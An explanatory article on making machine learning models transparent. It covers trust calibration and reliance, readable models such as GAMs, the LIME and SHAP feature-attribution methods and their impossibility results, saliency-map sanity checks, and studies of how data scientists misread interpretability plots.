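# Making the workings of machine learning models transparent to the people who use them

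## What calibrated trust in a learned model requires

Transparency in machine learning is the attempt to show people how a learned model reaches its outputs, so that they can judge what it can do and where it will fail. A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting numbers (weights) to data rather than from rules a person wrote. Most spam filters, chatbots, credit-scoring systems and systems that read X-rays work this way. The people who have to judge these models include practitioners, who build, test or deploy them, and the doctors, lenders or managers who must decide what to do with a model's answer.

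Training produces the weights of a model, such as one that estimates a pneumonia patient's risk of death from a hospital record. The training program starts with arbitrary weights. It then repeatedly computes a risk for each past patient, compares the results with what happened to those patients, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. No one writes down at any stage what the model should do about a 70-year-old with a fever.

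If a model is a short weighted sum, a reader can work out its behaviour from the weights, because each weight gives the amount that one feature adds to the score. A neural network is harder to understand because its input passes through many layers of sums with a non-linear step after each, so the effect of one weight depends on the other weights and on the input. Someone who knows every weight still has to run the calculation to learn the answer for a given case, and that answer may reveal little about the next case. Engineers complained about this long before the present models. Luke Muehlhauser collected some of these complaints in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2013 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including one from 2005 that a network's behaviour lies "scattered across its weights and links". In *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, Mei,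 Saxon and colleagues (2023) still reported that even experts often do not know how such a system gets from input to output.

### What average accuracy leaves out

Practitioners usually test a model instead of examining how it works. They hold back part of the data, run the model on it and count the right answers. The result is an average, which is consistent with many patterns of error. A model that is right 95% of the time may make its errors at random, or it may get every case wrong in a group that makes up 5% of the data. Vaughan and Wallach, in *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, describe a commercial system that classified faces by gender. When researchers broke its errors down by group, they found particularly high error rates for women with short hair who wore no make-up and were not smiling.

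Breaking the average down doesn't help when the test data cannot show the fault. Vaughan and Wallach also describe a project from the 1990s in which researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them. One model consisted of rules that people could read, and one of its rules lowered the predicted risk for patients with asthma. The hospitals had sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where most did well, and the model learned from those outcomes. Held-back data from the same hospitals would have supported the rule, since those patients had received the same care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent home the people who most needed hospital care. The researchers caught the error because they could read the rule and knew enough medicine to find it odd.

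### Early statements of the aim

According to Muehlhauser's essay, a common view is that black-box testing, which uses only a system's inputs and outputs, gives some confidence that the system will behave as intended, but people have more ways to check it if they can also inspect how it works. Many of the most useful methods in AI are among the least transparent. On this view, it makes sense to invest disproportionately in transparent methods and in techniques for making opaque methods more transparent.

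Muehlhauser then raises doubts about the essay's own account. A system of 200 logical rules may be easier to follow than a network of 200 nodes, but it is much less clear whether that holds at 100,000 of each. He also asks how much of a system's transparency comes from the system itself and how much from the interface people use to inspect it. This second doubt matters a good deal because it implies that transparency depends partly on the person looking.

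Three years later the computer scientist Tom Dietterich started from that person. Dietterich (2016), in *Issues Concerning AI Transparency*, a set of slides, listed what someone must understand about an AI system in order to work with it:

- what the system knows and does not know;
- what it can and cannot do;
- the situations in which it does and does not deserve trust;
- how it will behave, including when it will stop to ask for clarification.

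The list describes a good mental model, which is a person's own picture of how a system works, used to predict what it will do. Nothing on the list requires an explanation of the system's internals. Vaughan and Wallach distinguish structural mental models, which help people understand how a system works, from functional ones, which help them use it without necessarily understanding it. A driver can have a sound functional model of a car without knowing what a camshaft is. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) points out that both kinds of mental model are particularly hard to maintain for learned models, because a system that keeps learning can change after its users have formed their picture of it.

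Dietterich also recalled an "explanation paradox" from the 1980s. Companies that sold expert systems (programs built from hand-written rules) found that customers insisted on a feature that explained the program's conclusions, but no one ever used it. People seemed willing to trust a system after only a little experience with it, perhaps because they assumed it worked from broad principles when it had memorised thousands of cases.

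### Trust, reliance and a worked example

People can easily come to trust a model without good reason. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in an uncertain situation where they are vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, and it does not always follow from trust. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. In one of Lee and See's examples of too much trust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation malfunctioned, until it ran aground. In an example of too little trust, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

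Calibrated trust is high where a system is reliable and low where it is not. Lee and See call this match between trust and capability "calibration". They add that trust should change appreciably when capability does (resolution) and should attach to particular functions and moments instead of to the system as a whole (specificity). The corresponding behaviour is appropriate reliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through people's behaviour, and argue that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on AI in the right places.

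Much depends on which of a model's answers people trust, as an example shows. A model answers 100 cases and is right on 80. Three people use it, and whenever one of them rejects its answer, that person decides alone and is right 60% of the time.

| Person | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Answers rejected | Final score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
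| Paul | 64 | 16 | 20 | 64 + 12 = 76 |
| Ines | 72 | 4 | 24 | 72 + 14.4 = 86.4 |

Ruth accepts every answer, so she does exactly as well as the model. Paul does worse than Ruth, even though his acceptance rate of 80% equals the model's accuracy and so looks like well-judged trust. He accepts 80% of right and wrong answers alike, so his rejections are no better than random. Only Ines can usually tell when the model is wrong. She accepts 90% of its right answers and only 20% of its wrong ones.

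In the table, rejecting a right answer replaces a certain point with a 60% chance of one, an average loss of 0.4 points. Rejecting a wrong answer gains 0.6 points on average. Someone who rejects *r* right answers and *w* wrong ones therefore scores 80 − 0.4*r* + 0.6*w* on average, and beats the model only if more than 40% of the rejected answers are wrong. Only 20% of the model's answers are wrong, so a person who rejects at random loses an average of 0.2 points per rejection. Telling Paul that the model is 80% accurate would help him only by persuading him to stop intervening. The example assumes that people are right 60% of the time whether the model is right or wrong. If the cases the model gets wrong are also harder for people, Ines gains less.

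Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, worked out how accuracy depends on reliance in yes-or-no decisions, where rejecting an answer means giving the opposite one. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and a person accepts 70% of its answers. Final accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on which answers the person accepts. Someone who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones should expect 58%. They also proved that a person without some ability to tell them apart never has a higher expected accuracy than the model alone.

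In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) use this distinction to measure loss. One part comes from following the model too often or too seldom, and the other from failing to distinguish cases where the model is more likely to be right from those where the person is. Figures on the model's accuracy may correct how often people follow it overall, but distinguishing the cases requires better information about each one, or more reason to attend to that information. Guo and colleagues also object that the usual definition of appropriate reliance, given above, treats all wrong acceptances alike, whether the person's own answer was about as likely to be right as the model's or far more likely. The objection seems correct for single decisions, where accepting an answer that turned out to be wrong may have been reasonable. Over many cases, the definition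 still distinguishes Ines from Paul.

### Debugging a model and deciding on one answer

Ines judges one answer at a time. She needs to know whether the model fails on cases like this one, but she does not strictly need to know why. A practitioner debugging the model does. Dietterich divides debugging into finding the ways the system fails, finding the cause of each failure, and removing the cause without creating new failures. A warning that the model is unreliable on asthmatic patients would be only a start. The practitioner must trace the error to the hospitals' admission practice, or the next model trained on the same records will probably repeat it.

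An explanation that suits one person may be of little use to another. In Vaughan and Wallach's example, a rejected loan applicant may want to know what would have to change for the lender to say yes, but that does not much help a data scientist looking for a bug. The National Academies' committee expects people in fast-moving operations to decide mainly from what a display shows them at that moment. Explanations, which concern what has already happened, will mostly improve the mental model they bring to the next occasion.

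### Four steps from explanation to reliance

An explanation is any account, in numbers, pictures or words, of why a model gave an output. For it to improve what people do with the model, four things have to go right:

1. The explanation is faithful: it matches what actually drove the output.
2. The person reads it correctly.
3. The reading lets the person predict what the model will do on new cases.
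4. The person acts on the prediction.

Later sections cover evidence on different steps. Proofs about feature attributions, which give each input feature a score for its part in an output, concern faithfulness. Studies of data scientists mostly concern reading, and experiments with people mostly concern prediction and action. A weakness at any step limits the whole process. To take invented figures, if each of the four steps worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, all four would work about 66% of the time, and a perfectly faithful explanation would raise that only to 73%. This suggests one reason why a better tool may make so little difference to judgement.

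People easily confuse an explanation's faithfulness with its plausibility, which is how convincing it seems. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive explanation that does not reflect the model's reasoning. They suggest that this may be the worst case. People cannot judge faithfulness from the explanation alone, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. The check has to involve the model itself. Dietterich suggested changing a feature or a component and observing the consequences. Any such check must also be able to refute the explanation, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) insists in discussing a method that describes a network's internal state in words. In practice, researchers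 use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still calls the problem open.

Perfect faithfulness is probably the wrong target for an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation must lose information because it approximates the model's reasoning, and they ask for measures of when it is faithful enough to be useful. Dietterich had earlier worried that some learned behaviour may have no short description. If so, more faithful explanations of that behaviour will be harder for people to understand.

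People can misread even an accurate explanation. Suppose a model judges a film review negative, and the explanation highlights the word "not". A reader may conclude that the model handles negation, though the highlight means only that the word lowered the score. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) traces such failures to how well users understand the model's reasoning, not to how convincing they find the explanation. More detail does not always help. Vaughan and Wallach report an experiment in which showing people a model's internals made them worse at catching its large mistakes.

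Simulatability, the measure for the third step, is how well someone can predict a model's output when given an explanation of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the standard test, in which people see an input and an explanation, but not the model, and predict the model's output. In a stricter version, counterfactual simulatability, they predict the output after a stated change to the input, such as removing asthma from a patient's record. Someone can predict an output without recognizing that it is wrong. Anyone who read the asthma rule could predict a low risk score for the next asthmatic patient, but they needed medical knowledge to see that the score would be a mistake.

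Users can fail to act correctly for reasons unrelated to the explanation, such as workload or the effort of stepping in. They can also make good decisions using an explanation that does not describe how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they accept those answers and make better decisions. These highlights would help someone in Ines's position, at least while the pattern lasted, because they indicate when the model is right. Better decisions therefore do not prove that an explanation is faithful. A practitioner could not use the same highlights to find the cause of an error, because the punctuation marks are chosen at random.

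## How readable models and feature attributions work, and what can be proved about them

An explanation is certain to match a model when the explanation is the model itself. People can read a short weighted sum directly, but weighted sums are crude. A weight on age adds the same amount of risk for every extra year, whereas the real risk of dying from pneumonia may barely change between 20 and 50 and then climb steeply. A generalized additive model (GAM) keeps the sum and replaces each weight with a curve. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, date the idea to 1986 and write it as

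F(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

where f₀ is a constant and each of the other terms is a curve that depends on one feature only. An invented pneumonia model might start at 5 points, add 6 for an age of 70 and 2 for a temperature of 39°C, and subtract 3 for asthma, which gives a risk score of 10. For yes-or-no outcomes, a fixed formula then turns the score into a probability.

Each curve is usually a weighted sum of predefined smooth functions (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025, *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*). Training looks for the weights that best fit the data, with a penalty on roughness so that the curves do not follow every random variation.

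No other feature affects the age curve, so plotting it shows everything the model does with age. A GAM trained on the hospital records from the previous section would probably show the asthma error as a negative number on the asthma graph, where a doctor could spot it. The practitioner could then set that number to zero by hand. Checking the other graphs afterwards would be wise, because the model might have learned part of the same effect from another feature, such as an inhaler prescription.

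A plain GAM cannot represent a fever that matters more in old patients than in young ones. An extension called GA²M adds a surface for each chosen pair of features, which a reader can view as a contour plot. Reading these plots soon becomes laborious, because 20 features make 190 possible pairs. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the surfaces learned by current methods have contours so irregular and local jumps so sharp that practitioners cannot interpret them or check them against what they know of the subject. Koike's alternative restricts every surface to one simple hump, and on six datasets it was about as accurate as standard GAMs.

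### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use readable models instead of explaining opaque ones. "Explanations must be wrong," Rudin writes, because an explanation that matched an opaque model everywhere would be a readable replacement for it. If an explanation matches the model 90% of the time, users do not know which 10% of cases it gets wrong.

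An explanation can match a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model calculates them. Rudin gives the example of a model that uses age and criminal history, but not race, to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Both features correlate with race in the data, so an explanation that uses race could predict the model's outputs fairly well, but it would misdescribe the calculation. When something goes wrong, the practitioner also has to troubleshoot both the original model and the explanation.

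Rudin's argument that explanations cannot be trusted if a tenth of them are wrong seems a little hasty. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation can lose information and still be useful. The problem is that post hoc explanations, which people compute after training for a model they cannot read, seldom come with a reliable way to tell where they fail.

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate on data in tables with meaningful columns. The main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS needs more than 130 items of information, but a learned model with three rules about age, sex and prior offences had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, and the team gained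 far more by reading results, finding mistakes in the data and trying again.

Rudin also offers a reason to expect accurate readable models in many fields. A finite dataset usually permits many different models of nearly equal accuracy, which together are called the Rashomon set. If that set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. Rudin presents this as a conjecture about typical data, but it is still a reason for practitioners to search for a readable model before settling for an opaque one.

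Later evidence mostly supports Rudin on tabular data. Doohan and colleagues reviewed 143 papers that compared GAMs with neural networks on 430 datasets, and found no consistent winner on the most common measures of accuracy. Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and those with more features, though their lead narrowed over time. Results varied greatly between papers in ways that the recorded dataset characteristics did not explain, so much may depend on how carefully each team tuned each model. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) tested a GAM with interactions on a large collection of tabular datasets, and it ranked in the top third of about 30 methods. The paper also reports an advantage for additive models when the test data differ from the training data.

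Language and images are harder for additive models. The brightness of one pixel means almost nothing without its neighbours, so a curve for that pixel would be useless for both prediction and interpretation. Gao and colleagues concede that additive models were insufficient for complex language tasks, and *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) reports that models designed for readability typically do worse than opaque ones on large, complex tasks.

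For images, Rudin proposes a neural network with an extra layer that compares parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. To classify a bird, the network adds up weighted similarities to, for example, a typical sparrow's head and throat. Such networks were about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. A reader can follow the final sum, but an ordinary network still computes the similarities, so the reader can see that two throats were scored as similar but not why.

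A similar compromise now exists for language. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs. A layer before the output splits each possible word's score exactly into contributions from more than 33,000 concepts with readable names, plus a part that has no names. The model's average benchmark performance came within about 10% of that of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The large network that decides how strongly each concept applies remains opaque. Steerling-8B weakens the claim that readable design must fail on language, but anyone who needs the strongest available model still has to use an opaque one.

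### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations, gives up on describing the whole model and describes its behaviour near one input. It is a black-box tool and works as follows:

1. Make many altered copies of the input.
2. Run the model on each copy.
3. Give more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
4. Fit a simple model, such as a weighted sum of a few features, to the results.

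The weights in the simple model serve as the feature attribution. Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, gives the formal version: from a class of simple models G, LIME picks the *g* that minimizes

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

The first term measures how badly *g* imitates the real model *f* in the neighbourhood πₓ of the input *x*. The second measures how complicated *g* is.

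Someone has to choose the neighbourhood, and that choice can reverse the sign of the fitted slope. For example, the output of the one-feature model g(x) = 3x − 2x² rises from 0 at x = 0 to a peak at x = 0.75, then falls to 1 at x = 1. A straight line fitted to points spread evenly on both sides of x = 1 has a slope of −1. A line fitted to points spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a slope of +1, and both lines correctly summarise the points they cover.

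The altered copies also often look unlike any real record. One might describe a newborn with a driving licence, for example. A model's behaviour on such copies may have little to do with its behaviour on real people. Galinkin points out that a designer can exploit such weaknesses to build a biased model whose explanations look unbiased.

### SHAP and the choice of baseline

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. The features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. Write v(S) for the output when only the features in the set S are known, and *n* for the number of features. The score of feature *i* is

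φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

with the sum running over every set S that leaves out *i*. The second bracket is the change in output when feature *i* joins the known features. The first bracket is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of S arrive before *i*. The score is therefore the average change that a feature makes when the features arrive in random order.

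Suppose a model adds 2 points of risk for fever and another 6 if the feverish patient is also over 65. For a patient with both features, we can count either feature first. If we count fever first, it adds 2 points and age then adds 6. If we count age first, it adds nothing and fever then adds 8. Averaging each feature's contribution over the two orders gives age a score of 3 and fever a score of 5. The scores sum to 8, the full difference between this patient and one with neither feature.

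With 20 features, there are more than a million sets S to consider, so the software usually approximates the result. According to Galinkin, the general-purpose approximations assume that features are independent, which real features seldom are.

A model usually cannot run with a feature missing, so calculating v(S) requires substitute values, called the baseline. The baseline may be a fixed reference, such as zero for every feature or a typical patient, or an average over many records. In a weighted sum, a feature's score is its weight times the difference between its value and the baseline. If each year of age adds half a point, a 70-year-old's age scores +15 against a baseline of 40, 0 against 70 and −5 against 80. All three scores are correct, but each uses a different comparison, so an explanation of why a patient is at risk must specify whom the patient is being compared with.

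The central point of *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) is that attribution scores have meaning only relative to assumptions such as the baseline, so researchers should report those assumptions along with the scores. If a bar chart omits the baseline, readers have to guess what the scores are measured against.

Readers can also mistake a feature's score for a fact about the world. Suppose a skin sensor responds to both body heat and room temperature. A good fever detector would subtract room temperature from the reading, even though room temperature is unrelated to who has a fever. SHAP and LIME both give room temperature a score. *Explainable AI needs formalization*, a 2026 critique, treats such scores as a failing of the methods, though they seem to describe the model correctly, since the detector does use room temperature. They mislead a doctor who takes a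 high score to mean that the feature is linked to the illness.

### Redundant features

Even a faithful set of scores can give a false impression when several features record the same thing. Consider a model that predicts income:

f = 5·x₁ + 5·x₂ + 8·age

Here x₁ and x₂ both record education on the same scale, perhaps as years of schooling and as highest qualification. For a person whose three features all equal 1, with a baseline of 0, the output is 18. Each feature adds the same amount regardless of the order in which the features are added, so the SHAP scores are 5 for each education feature and 8 for age. Age ranks first, although the two education features together contribute 10.

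The scores are exact, and a reader who knows that the two columns belong together can add them up. But in a chart with dozens of features and cryptic column names, readers can easily miss that they are related. Developers interviewed for *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) wanted ways to combine related features for this reason. Using a readable model would not remove the problem, because this model is already a GAM.

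If x₁ and x₂ are always equal in real data, the model 10·x₁ + 8·age makes the same predictions for every real person. Its scores for x₁, x₂ and age are 10, 0 and 8, so education now ranks first. Training could produce either model by chance. The Rashomon set, which gave Rudin reason to hope for readable models, also contains models whose features rank in different orders.

A variant called conditional SHAP fills in missing features with values that fit the known ones, so once x₁ is known, x₂ is too. If every feature averages 0 and age is unrelated to education, both models get scores of 5, 5 and 8. The scores no longer depend on which model training found, but x₂ now gets 5 points in a model that ignores it. The practitioner has to decide whether the scores should describe the model's arithmetic or the information in the data.

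Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) gave a short proof of this dilemma in *The Attribution Impossibility*. Suppose two equally good models use a pair of correlated features in opposite proportions. A ranking faithful to each model must reverse the order of the pair, so no method can be both faithful and stable under retraining unless it declares a tie. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had feature rankings that were unstable under retraining. In one of their examples, a lender's model uses income and the ratio of debt to income, and the main reason given to a rejected applicant could depend on the random numbers that started the training. Their remedy is to average the scores over at least 25 retrained models and report ties as ties. The average describes the data more stably, but it may not match the one model that judged a rejected applicant.

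Rankings for a whole dataset lose more information. Okeson and colleagues explain that the standard software ranks features by their average score, ignoring signs. A feature that scores 10 for one patient in a hundred and 0 for the rest averages 0.1, so it ranks below a feature that scores 0.2 for everyone, even though it may matter more for those few patients than everything else combined. The next section describes this and other ways data scientists misread SHAP plots.

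### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for a large family of methods, people can't safely infer from a feature's positive score that a little more of that feature will raise the output further. The family includes SHAP and integrated gradients. Integrated gradients, a method for neural networks, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up each feature's effect along the way.

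The theorem has three main conditions:

- **Completeness.** The scores sum to the model's output for the input minus its output for the baseline (or its average output, if the baseline is a set of records).
- **Linearity.** The scores for a sum of models are the sums of their scores, so that in a GAM each feature gets the score its own curve would earn alone.
- **A rich enough class of models.** The class must contain models that behave differently near the input yet can make up the difference elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

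Under these conditions, a person who sees only the scores may do no better than random guessing when asked how the model behaves near the input.

An example with one feature shows why. The baseline is 0, the input is 1, and the two models are f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x², the curve from the LIME example. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so by completeness any such method must give the feature a score of 1 in both. But increasing x slightly from 1 raises f, which has a slope of 1 there, and lowers g, which has a slope of −1.

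Any rule that uses only the score to guess whether a small increase raises the output has the same probability *p* of giving "yes" for both models, because their scores are the same. The guess is correct for f with probability *p* and for g with probability 1 − *p*, so for at least one of the models it is correct with probability at most 1/2.

Similar examples exist for any score *a* and any slope *s*. The curve (2a − s)x + (s − a)x² is 0 at the baseline, equals *a* at the input and has slope *s* there. Setting a = 1 and s = −1 gives g. With a score of 100, the curve can be rising steeply, flat or falling steeply at the input. Linearity extends the result to many features, because a GAM can be built from such curves with each score and slope chosen separately.

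A theorem about all models need not hold for a narrower class. If the model must be a weighted sum, the score of 1 does reveal the slope, because a weighted sum cannot bend between 0 and 1. The argument also needs some distance between the baseline and the input. The theorem does not cover LIME, because LIME's scores need not sum to any particular total, but the choice of neighbourhood can still mislead its users.

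How much the theorem matters in practice depends on the question. The score of 1 correctly answers "how much higher is the output here than at the baseline?", but it is misleading when used to advise a loan applicant to raise a feature slightly. The theorem also describes the worst case, and trained models may bend less than its examples do. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports a small test that also gives some reason for less concern. It applied SHAP to a language model's internal features, found with sparse autoencoders (explained in a later section). The scores for individual sentences carried real information about the direction of each feature's effect when researchers deleted it. However, deleting a feature is a large change, like the comparison with a baseline that SHAP describes, so the test does not show what a small change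 would do.

### Asking the model directly, and attempts at repair

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau and colleagues advise people to define the task concretely before choosing a method. Once the task is clear, they say, running the model many times can outperform more complicated attribution methods. To learn whether a small increase in *x* raises the output, one can run the model at *x* = 1 and *x* = 1.01. The first model's output rises from 1 to 1.01 and the second's falls from 1 to about 0.99, so two runs of each model answer a question that no attribution score could.

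This is sound advice, and close to Dietterich's suggestion that people change a feature and watch what happens. But the person has to know what to ask. A model with many features allows far more combinations of changes than anyone can try, and some make no sense. For example, raising x₁ in the income model while holding x₂ fixed describes a person who cannot exist. Feature attributions are popular partly because people want an overview before they have a question, which direct queries do not provide.

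Some defenders of attribution have tried to repair the methods. *VARSHAP* (2025) accepts that SHAP scores depend on the model's behaviour far from the input, and proposes local scores based on how much the output varies when features vary near the input. This addresses the problem shown by the theorem but changes what the scores mean, since they no longer account for the distance from a baseline.

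Another group of critics objects to the way SHAP defines v(S). A small invented model shows the problem. It has two yes-or-no features, all four combinations are equally common, and its outputs are:

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | 4 | 0 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |

When both features equal 1, x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores −0.5, although one would expect x₁ to get the credit because it fixes the output at 1 whatever x₂ is. Learning x₁ first moves the expected output from the overall average of 1.5 to 1, a change of −0.5. Learning x₁ after x₂ moves it from 0.5 to 1, a change of +0.5. These two changes cancel, which gives x₁ its score of 0.

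*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives examples of misleading SHAP scores, including some for models that output numbers, as this one does. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the problem to v(S), defends Shapley's formula, and proposes a logic-based repair. If, for instance, v(S) were 1 when the known features are enough to fix the output and 0 otherwise, x₁ would score 1 and x₂ would score 0, as intuition suggests. The disagreement is about what "important" means. SHAP measures how a feature shifts an average, whereas its critics want to know whether the feature determines the output in the given case. Practitioners who have not decided which they want are likely to mistake one for the other.

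### Saliency maps and random weights

Attributions for images are usually shown as a saliency map, a heatmap laid over the picture. The simplest kind colours each pixel by how much the score for a class, such as "husky", would change if that pixel changed slightly. A popular refinement, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their maps.

The bright areas of a saliency map often trace the object, which looks convincing but is weak evidence of how the model classified the image. Rudin gives an example in which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", made from the same photograph of a husky, looked essentially the same. Someone who saw only the husky map would have been reassured by it. Saliency maps tend to pick out edges, and a picture's edges are the same whichever class the map is meant to explain.

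In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroyed what it had learned, and drew the maps again. A map that explains what the network learned should change drastically. Some methods passed, including the simple kind described above. Others, such as guided backpropagation, produced nearly the same maps as before, because those maps showed the image's outlines and very little about the network.

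Adebayo and colleagues also proposed a version that shuffles the training labels. *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models*, a 2023 study of brain scans, used this version. The researchers trained networks for 1,000 passes through data with shuffled labels, long enough to memorize most of the labels. Accuracy reached between 76% and 95% on the training data but stayed close to chance on new data. The researchers then compared these networks' attributions with those of networks trained on the true labels. If a method gives similar attributions for both, its attributions cannot show which real patterns a network has found.

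These checks can only rule methods out. A program that turned the weights into an arbitrary pattern of dots would explain nothing, but it would pass the random-weights test because new weights would give new dots.

Maps can also be too sensitive for their users' purposes. *Signal or noise?*, a 2026 study of networks that read electrocardiograms, compared attribution maps from networks trained on the same data with different random starting points. All the networks were accurate, but their maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. For the simple task of recognizing a normal heart rhythm, where few parts of the trace should matter, it was 0.57. The maps may be unreliable, or they may correctly show that the networks rely on different parts of the trace, like the income models that divide education differently between two columns. In either case, a cardiologist would be unwise to treat one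 map as a discovery about hearts. Even a stable map with a bright patch over the T-wave, one of the bumps in the trace, would not show whether the network used the wave's height, shape or timing.

### Disagreement between methods

People who distrust one method may try several and look for agreement. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues applied popular attribution methods to the same models and inputs. They found that the methods often disagreed about which features mattered most, in what order, and even whether a feature pushed the output up or down. Most of the data scientists they surveyed had no principled way to choose between conflicting explanations and relied on habits and preferences.

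The theorem's example makes the finding less surprising. For g(x) = 3x − 2x² at x = 1, a method based on the local slope gives −1, while SHAP and integrated gradients give +1, and neither is an error. Sarpong and Commey trace much of the disagreement to assumptions of this kind, and they ask researchers to state them using a ten-item checklist. Some differences disappear when the settings match. Galinkin reports a proof that SmoothGrad and a version of LIME give the same explanation on average if both use the same random noise.

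If methods disagree because they measure different things, taking a vote among them makes little sense. Averaging the two scores for g gives 0, which would suggest that the feature has no effect. The disagreement is more useful as a warning that the model is nonlinear somewhere between the baseline and the input, which a few direct runs of the model can confirm.

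## What data scientists do with interpretability tools

A graph that accurately shows a fault in a model is useful only if someone recognizes the fault. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested whether data scientists recognize such faults. They interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems in their daily work, built those problems into a dataset and a set of questions, and watched 11 people look for them.

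### The spike at age 38

The data came from the US census of 1994, and the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant received the data, a trained model, a printed tutorial and one tool. Six of them used a GAM, which has a curve for each feature, and five used SHAP, which divides each output among the features. The researchers tested six issues:

| Issue | What the researchers did | Participants who noticed |
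|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Replaced the age of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average | 4 of 11 |
| Changes over time | Asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work well today | 10 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three different labels | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Recorded education in two columns | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Grouped weekly working hours into four wide bands | 3 of 11 |
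| Too little evidence | Asked for improvements to the model on the basis of 20 wrong predictions | 8 of 11 |

An issue counted as noticed if the participant expressed any confusion or suspicion, or wanted to run more tests. Even by this generous standard, participants noticed an average of only 2.5 issues each. Their mean confidence that they understood the plots was 5.6 out of 7.

The two issues that most participants noticed came up in questions that nearly gave them away, such as whether a 1994 model still works. The other four issues were in the data, and participants found them in only 11 of 44 possible instances. For example, only three people pointed out that the model split importance between two education columns containing the same information, as in the previous section's income model.

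The age fault should have been easier to see. Practitioners often fill gaps in a column with its average. The researchers imitated a careless version of this practice, filling in the average age, 38, only for high earners, so being 38 became a sign of a high income. If 250 people in a dataset really are 38 and 75 of them earn more than $50,000, changing the ages of another 250 high earners to 38 raises the share of high earners at that age from 30% to 65%. The shares at 37 and 39 hardly change. The model learned this jump, and the plots accurately showed it as a spike. A lender who used such a model would overestimate the income of a typical 38-year-old.

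One GAM user saw the spike and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." A SHAP user tested the data, found that the results agreed with the plot, concluded "All's good!" and gave the highest possible confidence rating. But the tests used the same altered ages, so the agreement was no evidence that the ages were real. Both participants could have predicted what the model would do with a 38-year-old, but neither asked why people should earn so much more at 38 than at 39.

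### Plots with the wrong names

Eleven people are too few to support firm percentages, so Kaur and colleagues also ran a survey. They recruited through company mailing lists and social media, and kept 197 responses from people with machine learning experience. About half saw the real plots. For the other half, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important, and vice versa. Anyone judging the plots by their content should have found the altered ones odd.

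People who saw the rearranged plots were less confident that the model was reasonable, whichever tool they used, but no less confident that the explanations were reasonable. Few people in any group voiced suspicions about the data, the model or the tool, and the rearranged plots did not significantly change that. They also did not change people's willingness to deploy the model. Across the whole survey, about two thirds of people rated the model's readiness above the middle of the scale, 14% were neutral and 18% gave low ratings.

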